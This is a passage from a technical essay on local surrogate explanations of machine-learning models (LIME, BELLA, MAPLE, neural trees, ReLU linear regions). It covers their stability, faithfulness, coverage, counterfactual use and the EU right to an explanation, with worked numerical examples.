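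Burger's third experiment is evidence against this inference. The black-box model was a random forest that used six features from the Adult dataset: age, working hours, type of employer, marital status, occupation and family relationship. For each of 250 people, Burger fitted LIME's linear surrogate, with binning switched off, to six samples of 1,500 cases. The first sample consisted of real records drawn from the person's 150 nearest neighbours, and the second was a fresh draw from the same records. For the next three, Burger shuffled the numerical columns, the categorical columns or all columns of the first sample, which kept each feature's values but broke the links between features. LIME's own sampler generated the sixth. Burger tested every surrogate on the same 50 real people, whose records had not been used to train the forest or fit the surrogates.

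| Cases used for the fit | Mean squared disagreement | Average gap (absolute) | Top feature differs from first fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.0064 | 0.043 | – |
| Real records, drawn again | 0.0064 | 0.044 | 8.0% |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 0.0064 | 0.034 | 16.4% |
| Categorical columns shuffled | 0.0066 | 0.034 | 17.6% |
| All columns shuffled | 0.0066 | 0.034 | 20.4% |
| LIME's own sampler | 0.0172 | 0.089 | 90.0% |

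Shuffling changed the feature with the largest coefficient for 16 to 20 percent of people but barely changed the disagreement. Sampling noise accounts for part of this, since a fresh draw from the same records changed the top feature for 8 percent. Shuffling also shrank the gap by about a fifth while the neighbourhood error stayed the same, so a smaller gap did not mean the equation fit similar people better.

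LIME's sampler did worse on every measure. Its average gap was 0.089, about twice that of the resampled real records. For the 50 test people, 18.08 percent of its equations' outputs fell below 0 or above 1, compared with 3.55 percent for the real records. Burger warns against judging LIME by this row, because its sampler differs from the others in several ways at once. It draws from the whole training set instead of a person's neighbours, spreads the cases more widely and ignores the links between features. The test also favours the resampled records, because the test cases were nearby real people too. Someone interested in hypothetical changes would need different test cases, and LIME might do better on those.

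How can equations with different coefficients fit equally well? One reason is that features overlap. If large flats nearly always have more rooms, an equation can give the credit to floor area, to rooms or to both, and the totals barely change. For a least-squares equation with two standardised features, moving an amount $\delta$ from one coefficient to the other raises the mean squared disagreement by

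$$2\delta^2(1-\rho)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the features among the cases used for the fit. Suppose the best equation has a typical error of 20, so the mean squared disagreement is 400, and nobody would mind if it rose to 420, a typical error of 20.5. With a correlation of 0.998, like that between tumour radius and perimeter, $\delta$ can be as large as 71. Coefficients of 50 and 50 could then become 121 and −21, and one feature would appear to lower the prediction. With a correlation of 0.31, $\delta$ can't exceed 4.

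Many models can be about equally accurate but have different forms. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, a term that *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) attributes to Leo Breiman. The usual examples are models of data, but a surrogate, which is a model of another model, has the same problem.

BELLA avoids the most extreme cases by removing features that the others nearly duplicate. The remaining coefficients are steadier, but each may include the effect of a removed feature.

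Burger gives another reason, which applies even if the features don't overlap. If the forest were exactly linear in the surrogate's features, every sample would give nearly the same coefficients. But when a model has curves or interactions between features, a linear surrogate can capture only part of its behaviour, and the sample determines which part.

The choice of equation may not matter to someone who only wants to estimate the prediction for a similar person, because all the equations give about the same total for people whose features occur in the usual combinations. It matters much more to someone who reads the largest coefficient as the main reason for a decision. An applicant might be told that marital status counted most against them, when an equation fitted to another draw from the same neighbours might have given occupation the largest coefficient.

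*A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2023) adds that a coefficient is usually read as the effect of changing one feature while the others stay the same, which is unrealistic when features tend to change together. Steady coefficients can still be wrong, since a method with a fixed random seed will return the same coefficient every time, whether or not it is right. Burger measured how much the coefficients changed without knowing which ones were right.

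### Agreement with the model and agreement with reality

A surrogate can also agree closely with a model without capturing what makes that model better than a simple one. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a single linear surrogate to its predictions over all cases. The surrogate's R-squared against the network was 0.92. Against the actual costs, R-squared was 0.87 for the network, 0.78 for an ordinary linear regression trained directly on the costs, and 0.67 for the surrogate.

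If the surrogate and the direct regression are both fitted by least squares and scored on the same cases, the surrogate cannot beat the regression, which is by definition the linear equation closest to the actual costs. The surrogate therefore cannot score above the regression's 0.78, compared with the network's 0.87, however well it imitates the network.

The drop to 0.67 is surprising. Under the same assumptions, it would mean that about 85 percent of the network's squared error followed a straight line, so a simple linear correction would have raised the network's score to 0.98. More likely, the surrogate was not the best possible line for the test cases. The argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.

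Eshbaugh's experiment with California house prices separates the two kinds of agreement more clearly. The network was trained on districts in the middle 80 percent of incomes. The surrogate's R-squared against the network was about 0.65 both in that range and in the richest tenth, which did not reflect a change in how well the two predicted actual prices. The surrogate was much less accurate than the network in the middle range but more accurate in the richest tenth, because the network did badly on districts unlike those it was trained on.

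Eshbaugh tested one equation for all cases. Separate local equations can together follow a curved model, so they may retain more of its accuracy. But using BELLA's equations in place of the black-box model, as Radulovic and colleagues suggest, would require testing them against real outcomes, since a small gap shows only that the equations agree with the model.

### What to report beside the equation

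Amparore and colleagues argue that explanations should always come with measures of their quality. Burger recommends keeping these measures separate, because any combined score would need a judgement about how much each one matters for the purpose at hand, and names no universal threshold for an acceptable error. For the rent equation, 550 + 7.5 × area − 20 × distance, a provider might print the following (the figures are invented):

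| | |
|---|---|
| Gap | 15 (total 1,110, prediction 1,095); intercept not adjusted |
| Typical error for similar flats | 16; for the 20 most similar, 22 |
| Test cases | 200 real flats not used in the fit, within 15 m² and 1 km of this one |
| Coefficients over 100 refits | Area 6.9 to 8.2; distance −38 to 3 |

The provider should report the gap as measured before any adjustment. If the provider has shifted the intercept or forced the equation through the explained case, it should disclose this on the form, since readers may otherwise take the match as a sign of quality. It should also report the typical error in the units of the prediction, once for the whole neighbourhood and once for the cases closest to the explained one. In this example, the equation is less accurate for the closest flats, which the overall figure alone would not show.

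The provider can also report an R-squared, but should state whether it was a target. *OptiLIME* (2020) found that a wider neighbourhood generally lowers LIME's R-squared and makes its coefficients steadier. It therefore lets the user set a required R-squared and looks for the widest neighbourhood that achieves it. If a provider has used such a method to reach 0.9, the R-squared of 0.9 on the form is a value the provider chose in advance.

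To measure the spread of the coefficients, the provider has to refit the equation to different samples of neighbours. With LIME, a new random seed is enough. *Stabilized-LIME for Model Explanation* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from breast-cancer data, asking for five features each time, and only three features appeared consistently. BELLA always returns the same equation for the same table, so the provider would have to draw a new sample of rows, with replacement, before each refit. Amparore and colleagues measure only how far the selected features overlap between runs, which misses a coefficient that stays in the equation but changes sign.

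In the rent example, the coefficient for area barely changes, so a tenant can reasonably say that the model adds about 7 or 8 for each extra square metre among similar flats. The coefficient for distance ranges from −38 to 3. The tenant can still use −20 in the sum, but shouldn't tell the landlord that the model takes off 20 for every kilometre.

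## Trading simplicity and coverage against faithfulness

A provider who finds an equation's typical error too large can apply the equation to fewer cases, which reduces its coverage, or add terms, which makes it more complex. If the model is curved, no single straight line is best for every purpose, even with only one feature.

### The best line for the neighbourhood misses the prediction

Suppose the black-box model is $f(x)=x^2$ and the explained case is x = 3, so the prediction is 9. The neighbours lie evenly between 3 − r and 3 + r. With u standing for x − 3, the model becomes

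$$f = 9 + 6u + u^2$$

The tangent keeps only the first two terms, 9 + 6u, or 6x − 9. It matches the prediction at x = 3 and is too low by u² everywhere else. The average of u⁴ over the neighbourhood is r⁴/5, so the tangent's typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.447r².

Raising the tangent reduces this error. Since u² averages r²/3 over the neighbourhood, the least-squares line is 6x − 9 + r²/3. Its mean squared error is r⁴/5 − r⁴/9, so its typical error is 0.298r², a third less than the tangent's. But at x = 3 this line is too high by r²/3.

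| Neighbourhood | Tangent: typical error | Least-squares line: typical error | Least-squares line: gap at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 to 3.5 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 1 to 5 | 1.79 | 1.19 | 1.33 |

No other line through the prediction has a smaller typical error than the tangent, so a provider who wants a smaller one has to use a line that doesn't reproduce the prediction exactly. The tangent is better for a customer who wants to recompute one prediction, while someone comparing several neighbouring cases is better off with the least-squares line. A provider who wants to promise a maximum error would raise the tangent by r²/2. This halves the largest error, from r² to r²/2, but the explained case then has an error that large.

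When the range widens from 2–4 to 1–5, the least-squares line's typical error quadruples, but its R-squared falls only from 0.99 to 0.97.

### How far a tangent stays within a tolerance

Taylor's theorem gives a similar limit for any smooth model. Let M be the largest curvature, in absolute value, along any straight line from the explained case to a neighbour. (For one feature, the curvature is the second derivative.) At a distance d, the tangent is then off by at most

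$$\frac{M}{2}\,d^2, \qquad\text{so it stays within a tolerance } \tau \text{ up to}\qquad d=\sqrt{\frac{2\tau}{M}}$$

For x², the curvature is 2 and the bound is d², which is exactly the tangent's error. In the earlier example, the predicted rent is a tenth of the squared floor area, so the curvature is 0.2. A tolerance of 10 allows flats up to 10 square metres larger or smaller than the explained one, and a tolerance of 40 extends this to 20 square metres.

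A stricter tolerance reduces coverage more when the model has many features. Cutting the tolerance to a quarter halves the distance over which the linear surrogate stays within it. If the cases are evenly spread, the surrogate then covers half as many cases when the model has one feature, a sixteenth as many when it has four, and about a thousandth as many when it has ten.

The bound is hard to use on a real black-box model because outsiders don't know M. Querying the model can reveal high curvature in one place but can't rule out higher curvature elsewhere. The features also need a common scale for distances between cases to be meaningful.

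The bound also fails for models whose predictions jump, such as random forests. Suppose the predicted rent changes by 200 at a certain distance from a station, and the flat being explained is at exactly that distance. A least-squares line through evenly spread neighbours on both sides then has a typical error of 50. Narrowing the neighbourhood makes the line steeper but does not reduce the error.

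### Complexity, faithfulness and coverage

Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, describe a three-way relation between complexity, faithfulness (which they call fidelity) and coverage. A surrogate must be complex to imitate the model faithfully everywhere. If it only has to imitate the model in a small region, it can fit better with the same number of terms, or equally well with fewer. But an equation that holds only in a tiny region is of little use, so they prefer the surrogate with more coverage when two are equally simple and faithful.

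A provider can therefore fix two of complexity, coverage and accuracy and see what is possible for the third. One of the paper's examples fixes the coverage and the number of terms and looks for the most accurate linear model. Another sets a minimum accuracy and examines how coverage varies with complexity. For a form that a customer fills in by hand, it seems sensible to fix the number of terms first, since people's patience limits it, then fix the tolerable error and accept whatever coverage results.

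Poyiadzi and colleagues tested this on the half-moons data with a neural network as the black box. They drew circles of different radii around one case, took 2,000 random points from each, and fitted a logistic regression to the network's output. With the widest circle, the first feature had a positive coefficient. With smaller circles, it was negative, and the surrogate agreed with the network more often. Neither the coefficients nor the agreement changed much between the two smallest circles.

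A simple curve can produce the same reversal. The tangent to x² at x = 1 has a slope of 2, but a line fitted to cases spread evenly from −10 to 2 has a slope of −8. Both slopes describe the model correctly, the first very close to x = 1 and the second over the whole range. A customer who receives only one slope can't tell that the other exists. Poyiadzi and colleagues therefore suggest fitting surrogates over a range of radii and letting the user compare them.

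They also varied the number of terms, using the Lasso on a diabetes dataset. As the radius shrank, the surrogates generally became more accurate and needed fewer terms.

These experiments measure how often the surrogate and the model choose the same class, which is an easier test than matching a numerical prediction. They also measure coverage by the radius of a circle, and that circle may contain many real cases or none.

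### What BELLA's benchmark compares

Radulovic and colleagues compared BELLA with three other methods on 12 datasets, with a neural network as the black-box model. They rescaled the errors and lengths so that they could average them over the datasets:

| | LIME | SHAP | MAPLE | BELLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (normalised) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Coverage | 3.8% | 0% | 24.6% | 49.5% |
| Length (normalised) | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.59 |

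BELLA also had the most similar explanations for neighbouring cases, scoring 0.85 out of 1 for robustness, compared with 0.75 for LIME, 0.69 for SHAP and 0.66 for MAPLE.

Radulovic and colleagues set LIME's explanations to the same length as BELLA's. At that length, LIME had twice the error and much less coverage, so its higher error came with no gain in simplicity or coverage.

MAPLE had a smaller error than BELLA but used longer equations. On the dataset with 81 features, MAPLE used all 81 and had an error of 1.05, while BELLA used about 14 and had an error of 14.24. MAPLE's explanations covered 4 percent of that dataset and BELLA's covered 53 percent. But on the car, servo and real-estate datasets, MAPLE had a smaller error and slightly to moderately more coverage, though its equations were longer and generally varied more between neighbouring cases. A provider who can accept such equations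 might still prefer MAPLE for data like these.

The table can't show how much accuracy BELLA gives up for its coverage. The errors appear to be measured at the explained cases, while the coverage counts other cases. An error of 0.05 therefore doesn't measure how well the equation fits the half of the dataset it supposedly covers. The methods also count coverage differently. MAPLE's figure includes every training case with a weight above zero, however small.

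SHAP has a zero gap (perfect faithfulness) and zero coverage because of the form of its explanation. Both figures would be the same on any dataset, so they don't show that faithfulness trades off against coverage. An explanation can have a zero gap and still cover nearby inputs. For example, the tangent to x² at 3 matches the curve exactly at that point and still gives a usable estimate at 3.2.

On the Wind dataset, at the other extreme, BELLA's neighbourhood was always the whole training set. Its single equation had an error of 1.69 at the explained cases, compared with 1.15 for MAPLE's local equations, which used all 14 features and gave weight to about 12 percent of the cases. Some of MAPLE's advantage comes from giving the closest cases more weight.

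BELLA could give two customers different equations even when it fits both equations to the same data. Equations fitted to the same cases should be identical, but on the Wind data they averaged 9.32 terms, so some were longer than others, and the robustness was 0.99 instead of 1. This is probably because each explained case puts the rows in a different order, which affects the cross-validation and so sometimes the choice of features.

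Radulovic and colleagues repeated the benchmark with a random forest as the black-box model. Average error and length were similar, but BELLA's average coverage rose to 64 percent. On the real-estate data, its coverage rose from 39 to 83 percent and its error from 2.01 to 5.04. MAPLE's error on that dataset also rose, from 1.48 to 2.55, so the forest was probably harder to imitate. But BELLA's error rose more, as one would expect from a method that accepts a worse fit in exchange for a wider neighbourhood.

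### Surrogates that bend

Another way to reduce the error is to use a surrogate that isn't linear. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* uses decision trees, in which each question compares one feature with a threshold and each leaf gives a value. To build a neural decision tree, the method starts with an ordinary tree and replaces each yes-or-no answer with a gradual transition, so that the output changes smoothly. It then adjusts the thresholds and leaf values to match the black-box model around the explained case.

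The black-box model was a neural network with four hidden layers. These are the R-squared values for three of the eight datasets:

| | Linear equation | Ordinary tree | Neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The neural tree did better than the linear equation on every dataset except Ames Housing. Some of the tree's advantage may come from how LIME chooses cases rather than from the limits of a linear equation. Other linear variants of LIME reached 0.913 on Ames Housing and 0.502 on California Housing, but no linear variant came close to either tree on the California data.

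An ordinary tree is easy for a person to use. If it has eight leaves, each at the end of three questions, the person makes three comparisons and reads off the value. In the experiment by Slack and colleagues, people were more accurate with trees than with logistic regressions. But all cases in the same leaf get the same value, as with LIME's bins.

A neural tree of the same size takes at least 62 steps, including 15 hyperbolic tangents. Its transitions can be gradual. At the setting used in the experiments, for example, an input one unit above a threshold counts as 0.76 of a "yes". With gradual transitions, every leaf contributes to the output, so the person can't compute it by following one path. According to the paper, users can still trace the path from root to leaf to extract rules, which may help them understand the tree but doesn't give them its output.

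The paper also defines an explanation as the neural tree's gradient at the explained case, again a list of coefficients. A provider could put these into a linear equation, but the R-squared of 0.960 is for the tree, not for that equation. On the California data, most of the improvement over the linear equation came from the ordinary tree, so a provider who wants customers to recompute the result should try the ordinary tree first.

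Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, use formulas as surrogates. Their software implements SLIME, a method by Fong and Motani that is unrelated to the S-LIME of Gaudel and colleagues. It builds formulas from additions, multiplications, reciprocals, sines and exponentials, then repeatedly alters and recombines the best ones. From the resulting candidates, it picks one that balances error against length. One of its formulas for California house prices is short enough to do on paper:

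$$-0.36x_2 + 1.43\,\frac{x_0}{x_5}$$

This takes four operations, plus two more to convert the result from standardised units into a price. An equation with all eight features would take 16. But the formula's weighted R-squared was −0.17, so predicting the local average for every case would have been more accurate.

The best of the five California formulas has an R-squared of 0.81 and takes about 15 operations, so the arithmetic is still manageable. However, the paper prints one of the formula's constants only as ε, for "small", and a reader can't multiply by that. The formula also contains the term $1/(x_6-2.27x_0)$, which becomes enormous when $x_6$ is close to $2.27x_0$, so a neighbour with such values would get an absurd total. Another formula includes the sine of a feature, so a person whose calculator is set to degrees will get the wrong answer.

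Tan and colleagues report that SLIME consistently outperformed LIME on their eight datasets. On the California data, LIME's R-squared ranged from −74.08 to −6.64. But they ran LIME with its default bins and wide neighbourhood, then tested it on cases close to the explained one. A straight line fitted to the same nearby cases as SLIME would have been a fairer comparison. Least squares can always fit a flat line at the average, so such a line should score about zero or better, and three of SLIME's five California formulas scored below zero. The results therefore don't show that a formula needs to be curved to do well in these neighbourhoods.

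### Exact equations inside a neural network

For one common kind of neural network, a linear equation can be perfectly faithful. In a ReLU network, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. Consider this small network with two features, a and b:

$$f(a,b)=\max(0,\;2a-b)+\max(0,\;b-3)$$

At a = 2 and b = 1, the first neuron's total is 3 and the second's is −2, so the second neuron outputs zero and the prediction is 3. As long as 2a is greater than b and b is below 3, the network equals 2a − b. For a neighbour with a = 2 and b = 2, the equation and the network both give 2. For one with a = 2 and b = 3.5, the equation gives 0.5 but the network gives 1, because the second neuron has switched on. In that region the network equals 2a − 3, so b no longer affects the prediction.

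Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, show how to get such an equation from the network's weights. With one hidden layer, the network can be written as

$$f(x)=w\,D\,(Wx+h)+c=(wDW)\,x+(wDh+c)$$

W and h hold the weights and constants of the hidden neurons, and w and c hold those of the output. D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. In the example, D removes the second neuron, which leaves coefficients of 2 and −1. In a deeper network, each layer has its own D, and the calculation multiplies all the matrices. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) uses the same property to explain classifiers, and lists the linear inequalities that define where each equation applies.

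These inequalities also show how far the equation reaches. *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023) gives the distance to the nearest edge of the region as

$$\min_{\text{neurons}}\frac{|\text{neuron's total}|}{\text{length of the total's gradient}}$$

Here the total includes the neuron's constant. In the example, the first neuron's edge is 3/√5 ≈ 1.34 from the explained case and the second's is 2 away. The equation is therefore exact for every case within 1.34 of the explained one, a guarantee that no fitted surrogate provides.

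In larger networks, the regions can be tiny. Sudjianto and colleagues trained a network with four layers of 40 neurons on about 7,900 credit records. The network used 7,423 different equations for them, nearly one per record, and each had up to 35 terms. Of the regions, 98.2 percent contained either a single record or only records of one class. A smaller network trained on about 400 Boston house prices had 155 equations, and the most widely used one covered 20 houses.

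*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that in a newly initialised network, before training, the average distance to the nearest region edge is inversely proportional to the number of neurons, so a network with ten times as many neurons would have edges about ten times closer. The number of regions along a straight line grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, far more slowly than the exponential growth that is possible in theory, but a region can still be so small that its equation applies to only one customer.

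An equation can still be useful outside the region where it is exact. For example, a ReLU network might approximate x² with straight pieces 0.1 wide. The piece centered at x = 3 is exact for only 0.05 on either side, but its equation is within about 1 of the network's output at x = 2 and x = 4, because the pieces follow the same curve. If a small error is acceptable, it is therefore worth testing the equation beyond its exact region.

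Sudjianto and colleagues shorten the list by merging regions with similar equations and absorbing the smallest regions into their neighbours. They found that this can sometimes improve predictions. But the merged equations form a new model that no longer reproduces the original network exactly, so a provider who uses them for explanations should either switch to the merged model or report how much its predictions differ from the original's.

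### Exact equations for language models

Language models have smooth nonlinear components, so they don't divide neatly into linear regions. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) nevertheless writes the output of several open models as a linear function of the input. The method calculates every nonlinear factor for one particular text and then treats it as a constant. The linear function reproduces the model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million.

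Swish, for example, is a component that multiplies its input x by $1/(1+e^{-x})$. At x = 2, the second factor is 0.881 and the output is 1.76. Freezing the factor gives the equation 0.881x, which is exact at x = 2. At x = 3, it gives 2.64, while the function gives 2.86. The tangent at x = 2 has a slope of 1.09 and gives 2.85. The frozen equation is thus another case where the sum matches the output but the coefficient is misleading about how the output changes with x. Golden acknowledges that the equation doesn't hold for neighbouring inputs and has to be recomputed for every text.

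The sum is also too large for anyone to do by hand. A model with three billion parameters represents each word or word fragment as 3,072 numbers, and Golden's equation has a 3,072 by 3,072 table of about 9.4 million coefficients for each word or fragment. The inputs are also embeddings, which a person can't interpret. Golden uses the tables for research instead, and finds that a few directions in each account for most of the output and often correspond to recognisable words.

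Even for research, an exact equation may be too specific. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) uses three language models to compare tables of local slopes at individual points with tables averaged over many points. It suggests that the local tables are probably noisier because they depend on the surrounding text as well as on the model's weights.

### Using an interpretable model from the start

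In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box ones. An explanation that always agreed with the black-box model could replace it, but one that sometimes disagrees is sometimes wrong, and users can't tell when. With an interpretable model, the explanation is the calculation that produced the decision. For a short linear model, the sum a customer computes is the prediction, so the gap is zero for every customer and the coverage is 100 percent.

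This dilemma doesn't apply to a single local explanation such as the ReLU equation 2a − b, which is exact in its region and simpler than the whole network. But Rudin's point holds for the complete set of explanations. The 7,423 credit equations, with the rules for when to use each, reproduce the network on its training records and are no easier to understand than the network.

The dilemma also has an approximate version. If y is the actual outcome and e stands for the typical error between two sets of values, then over the same cases

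$$e(g,y)\le e(f,y)+e(g,f)$$

Suppose a network's predicted rents are typically 60 away from the actual rents, and one short equation for all flats is typically 16 away from the network's predictions. The equation's typical error against the actual rents is then at most 76, and only about 62 if the two errors are unrelated. A surrogate this faithful could replace the network with little loss of accuracy. A surrogate that is typically 80 away from the network may be a poor replacement, but it also explains the network poorly. The Wind data would be a good place to test this, because BELLA already uses the whole dataset for each equation there.

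The usual argument for black-box models over simpler ones is that they are more accurate. Radulovic and colleagues write that accurate predictions usually require the complex models that people want explained. In Eshbaugh's insurance example, the neural network predicted actual costs better than a linear regression. If better predictions lead to better medical or lending decisions, a simpler model could harm the people it was meant to help.

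Rudin disputes that this is generally true for tables of meaningful features. Vidal and Ferry point to the Rashomon effect as a reason to expect otherwise. The many models that predict about equally well may include a simple one, which a provider can choose without losing accuracy. They also quote Rudin and colleagues' remark that "understandable models have understandable flaws", meaning that people can find and correct the flaws more easily.

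A simple, accurate model may exist but be hard to find. Choosing the best few features for a linear equation is computationally hard in general, and with 30 features there are already about a billion possible subsets. But Vidal and Ferry report that solvers for these problems have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s because of better algorithms and hardware. One recent method for sparse regression handles up to 100,000 features. Eshbaugh's result concerns only a linear equation, and a short decision tree or a scoring system might have matched the network more closely.

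A provider can find out whether a simple model is accurate enough by training one directly on the actual outcomes, such as a four-term equation for rents. If the equation predicts new rents about as well as the network, the provider has little reason to keep the network and explain it with surrogates. If it does clearly worse, the provider can weigh the network's added accuracy against the drawback of giving customers an equation that doesn't quite produce their prediction. A short equation in the original inputs is unlikely to be a serious alternative for images and text, where a single pixel or embedding value means little by itself.

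## Using the equation to work out what would change the result

Someone who receives an unwelcome prediction usually wants to know what would have led to a better one. A linear equation can tell them, because a person can solve it for a feature as well as for the total. The change needed in feature $i$ is

$$\Delta x_i=\frac{\text{target}-\text{explained value}}{w_i}$$

The rent equation, 550 + 7.5 × area − 20 × distance, gives 1,110 for the flat of 80 square metres at 2 km. To reach 1,200, the flat would need 90 ÷ 7.5 = 12 more square metres. Changing only the distance would require a change of 90 ÷ (−20) = −4.5 km, which is impossible because the flat is only 2 km from the centre. A landlord looking for another flat to buy could also combine the two changes and reach 1,200 with one that is 1 km closer and about 9.3 square metres larger.

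The formula starts from the explained value of 1,110, but the black-box model predicted 1,095 for this flat. Raising that prediction to 1,200 takes 105 ÷ 7.5 = 14 more square metres, if the gap of 15 stays the same. It probably will for a small change, so 14 is the better estimate.

Unstable coefficients do more harm in this calculation than in the original sum. The provider's form gives a range of 6.9 to 8.2 for the area coefficient and −38 to 3 for the distance coefficient. Adding 90 to the rent would therefore take between 11 and 13 extra square metres. A tenant who wants to pay 60 less would have to look 3 km further out if the distance coefficient is −20, but 12 km further out if it is −5. If it is 3, moving further out would raise the rent.

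### Putting the changed case to the model

The figure of twelve square metres comes only from the surrogate. To check it, someone has to enter the changed flat's details into the black-box model and read the new prediction. This step is easy to skip because the equation has already produced a number.

The model that predicts rent as a tenth of the squared floor area gives 640 for a flat of 80 square metres, and the landlord wants 800. The line fitted to the whole city has a slope of 12, so according to that line the flat needs 13.3 more square metres. But the model predicts 871 for a flat of 93.3 square metres, so the landlord would have paid for about four square metres too many.

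The query also provides a better slope. The prediction rose by 231 over 13.3 square metres, or 17.3 per square metre. Dividing 160 by 17.3 gives 9.2 more square metres, for which the model predicts 796. Two queries therefore get within 4 of the target, although the original slope was a quarter too low. This correction works for smooth models, but if the predictions change in steps, the next query may land on the wrong side of a step.

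A what-if answer can also fail because the changed case lies outside the neighbourhood. The provider's form for the rent equation covered flats within 15 square metres and 1 km of the explained one. A flat 12 square metres larger is covered, but one 3 km further out is not. The error of a straight line on a curved model grows with distance from the explained case, so the equation is least reliable for people who need a large change.

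Another problem is that features can be correlated. Suppose the model adds 6 for each square metre and 30 for each room, and flats in the neighbourhood have one more room for every 20 square metres. An equation that leaves out rooms then has a coefficient of 6 + 30 ÷ 20 = 7.5 for area. This is right for comparing existing flats, since the larger ones usually have more rooms. But if a landlord adds 12 square metres without adding a room, the equation gives an increase of 90, while the model's prediction rises by only 72.

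Changing one feature can also change others. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the example of income, which affects savings. An applicant who finds a better-paid job may later have more savings too, so the prediction could rise by more than the income term suggests. If the model also counts years with the same employer, changing jobs would reset that count, which could lower the prediction. The equation can account for these effects only if it has a term for each feature that changes and the applicant enters all the new values.

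Finally, people can't change some features, such as their age. Radulovic and colleagues warn that people may adjust other features to raise their credit score without becoming more creditworthy.

### BELLA's counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a changed case that would have received a different prediction. BELLA can build one from real cases in the table instead of solving its equation for the target prediction. In the telecom example, an analyst might ask why the model valued a customer at 551 dollars and not 1,000. BELLA finds candidate customers whose predictions are within 5 percent of 1,000 and fits a new equation around each one. It then replaces the original customer's values with a candidate's for the features in that candidate's equation.

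This replacement does not use the coefficients. The altered customer matches the candidate on every feature in the candidate's equation, so the equation gives both the same total. The black-box model may still give them different predictions, because it can also use features that are not in the equation, and the altered customer keeps the original values for those features.

To choose among the candidates, BELLA minimises

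$$d(x,x')+\frac{d(x,\hat x)}{k}$$

where $x$ is the original customer, $x'$ the candidate, $\hat x$ the altered customer and $k$ the number of features changed. The distance $d$ is the one BELLA uses to find neighbours. The first term favours candidates who resemble the customer, and the second favours a small average change per feature. Suppose one candidate is at a distance of 3 and requires changes to two features that add up to 2. Its score is 3 + 1 = 4. Another is at a distance of 3.2 and requires changes to five features that add up to 2.5, for a score of 3.2 + 0.5 = 3.7. BELLA picks the second, although it requires more change in total.

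Radulovic and colleagues prefer many small changes because a large change to a few features might involve something hard to alter, such as age. But changing more features also makes it more likely that age is among them. BELLA has no list of features that must stay fixed, and they acknowledge that its advice to a patient could be to become ten years younger. A provider could avoid this by considering only candidates who match the person on the features that must stay fixed.

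The BELLA paper also says that the method produces only real examples. This is true of the candidates, but the altered customer combines values from two people and may be impossible. For instance, the customer could take on the candidate's total call time but keep their own much smaller number of calls.

To test the method, Radulovic and colleagues set targets above or below each prediction by 30 percent of the dataset's range. With a neural network as the black-box model, the average normalised error was 0.14, compared with 0.05 for BELLA's ordinary explanations. These are some of the errors in the original units:

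| Dataset | BELLA, ordinary | BELLA, counterfactual | LIME, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike | 224.70 | 1,053.64 | 579.76 |
| Superconductivity | 14.24 | 57.50 | 23.17 |
| Iranian Churn (telecom) | 24.40 | 30.49 | 172.13 |
| Real estate | 2.01 | 1.76 | 4.97 |

The largest counterfactual errors are clearly lower than LIME's ordinary errors on three of the 12 datasets and higher on seven. They are about 1.8 times as large on Bike and 2.5 times as large on Superconductivity, although the paper says that even the largest counterfactual errors are lower than LIME's ordinary errors or comparable to them.

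On Bike and Superconductivity, BELLA's suggested changes apparently brought the result no closer to the target, on average, than changing nothing would have. Leaving every case unchanged would miss every target by 30 percent of the range. In the public versions of these datasets, bike rentals range from 0 to 3,556 an hour, and the temperatures at which materials become superconducting range from about 0 to 185 kelvin. The errors would therefore be about 1,067 rentals and 55.5 kelvin, almost the same as BELLA's.

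Good results on one model may not carry over to another. When the black-box model for the telecom data was a random forest, the counterfactual error rose from about 30 dollars to 321 dollars, while the error of the ordinary explanations fell to 17 dollars. If a suggested change misses the target, Radulovic and colleagues recommend weakening the Lasso penalty so that the equation keeps more features, but somebody has to query the model to find out that the change missed.

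### What European law asks for

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to such automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit.

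An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought CK should receive something close to an equation she could recompute. This included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. In the expert's view, the agency would also have to list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

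In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union set a different standard, holding that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this standard. But the Court said that the Viennese court could accept an explanation of the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. The complexity of the model doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. A company that claims the information is a trade secret has to show it to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

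A four-term equation is hardly a complex formula, and it can also answer what-if questions. But if its features are standardised and it comes without instructions, it might still fail the test of intelligibility. A better explanation would state the result in words, such as "with 14 more square metres, the predicted rent would have been 1,200", and print the equation underneath for anyone who wants to try other changes.

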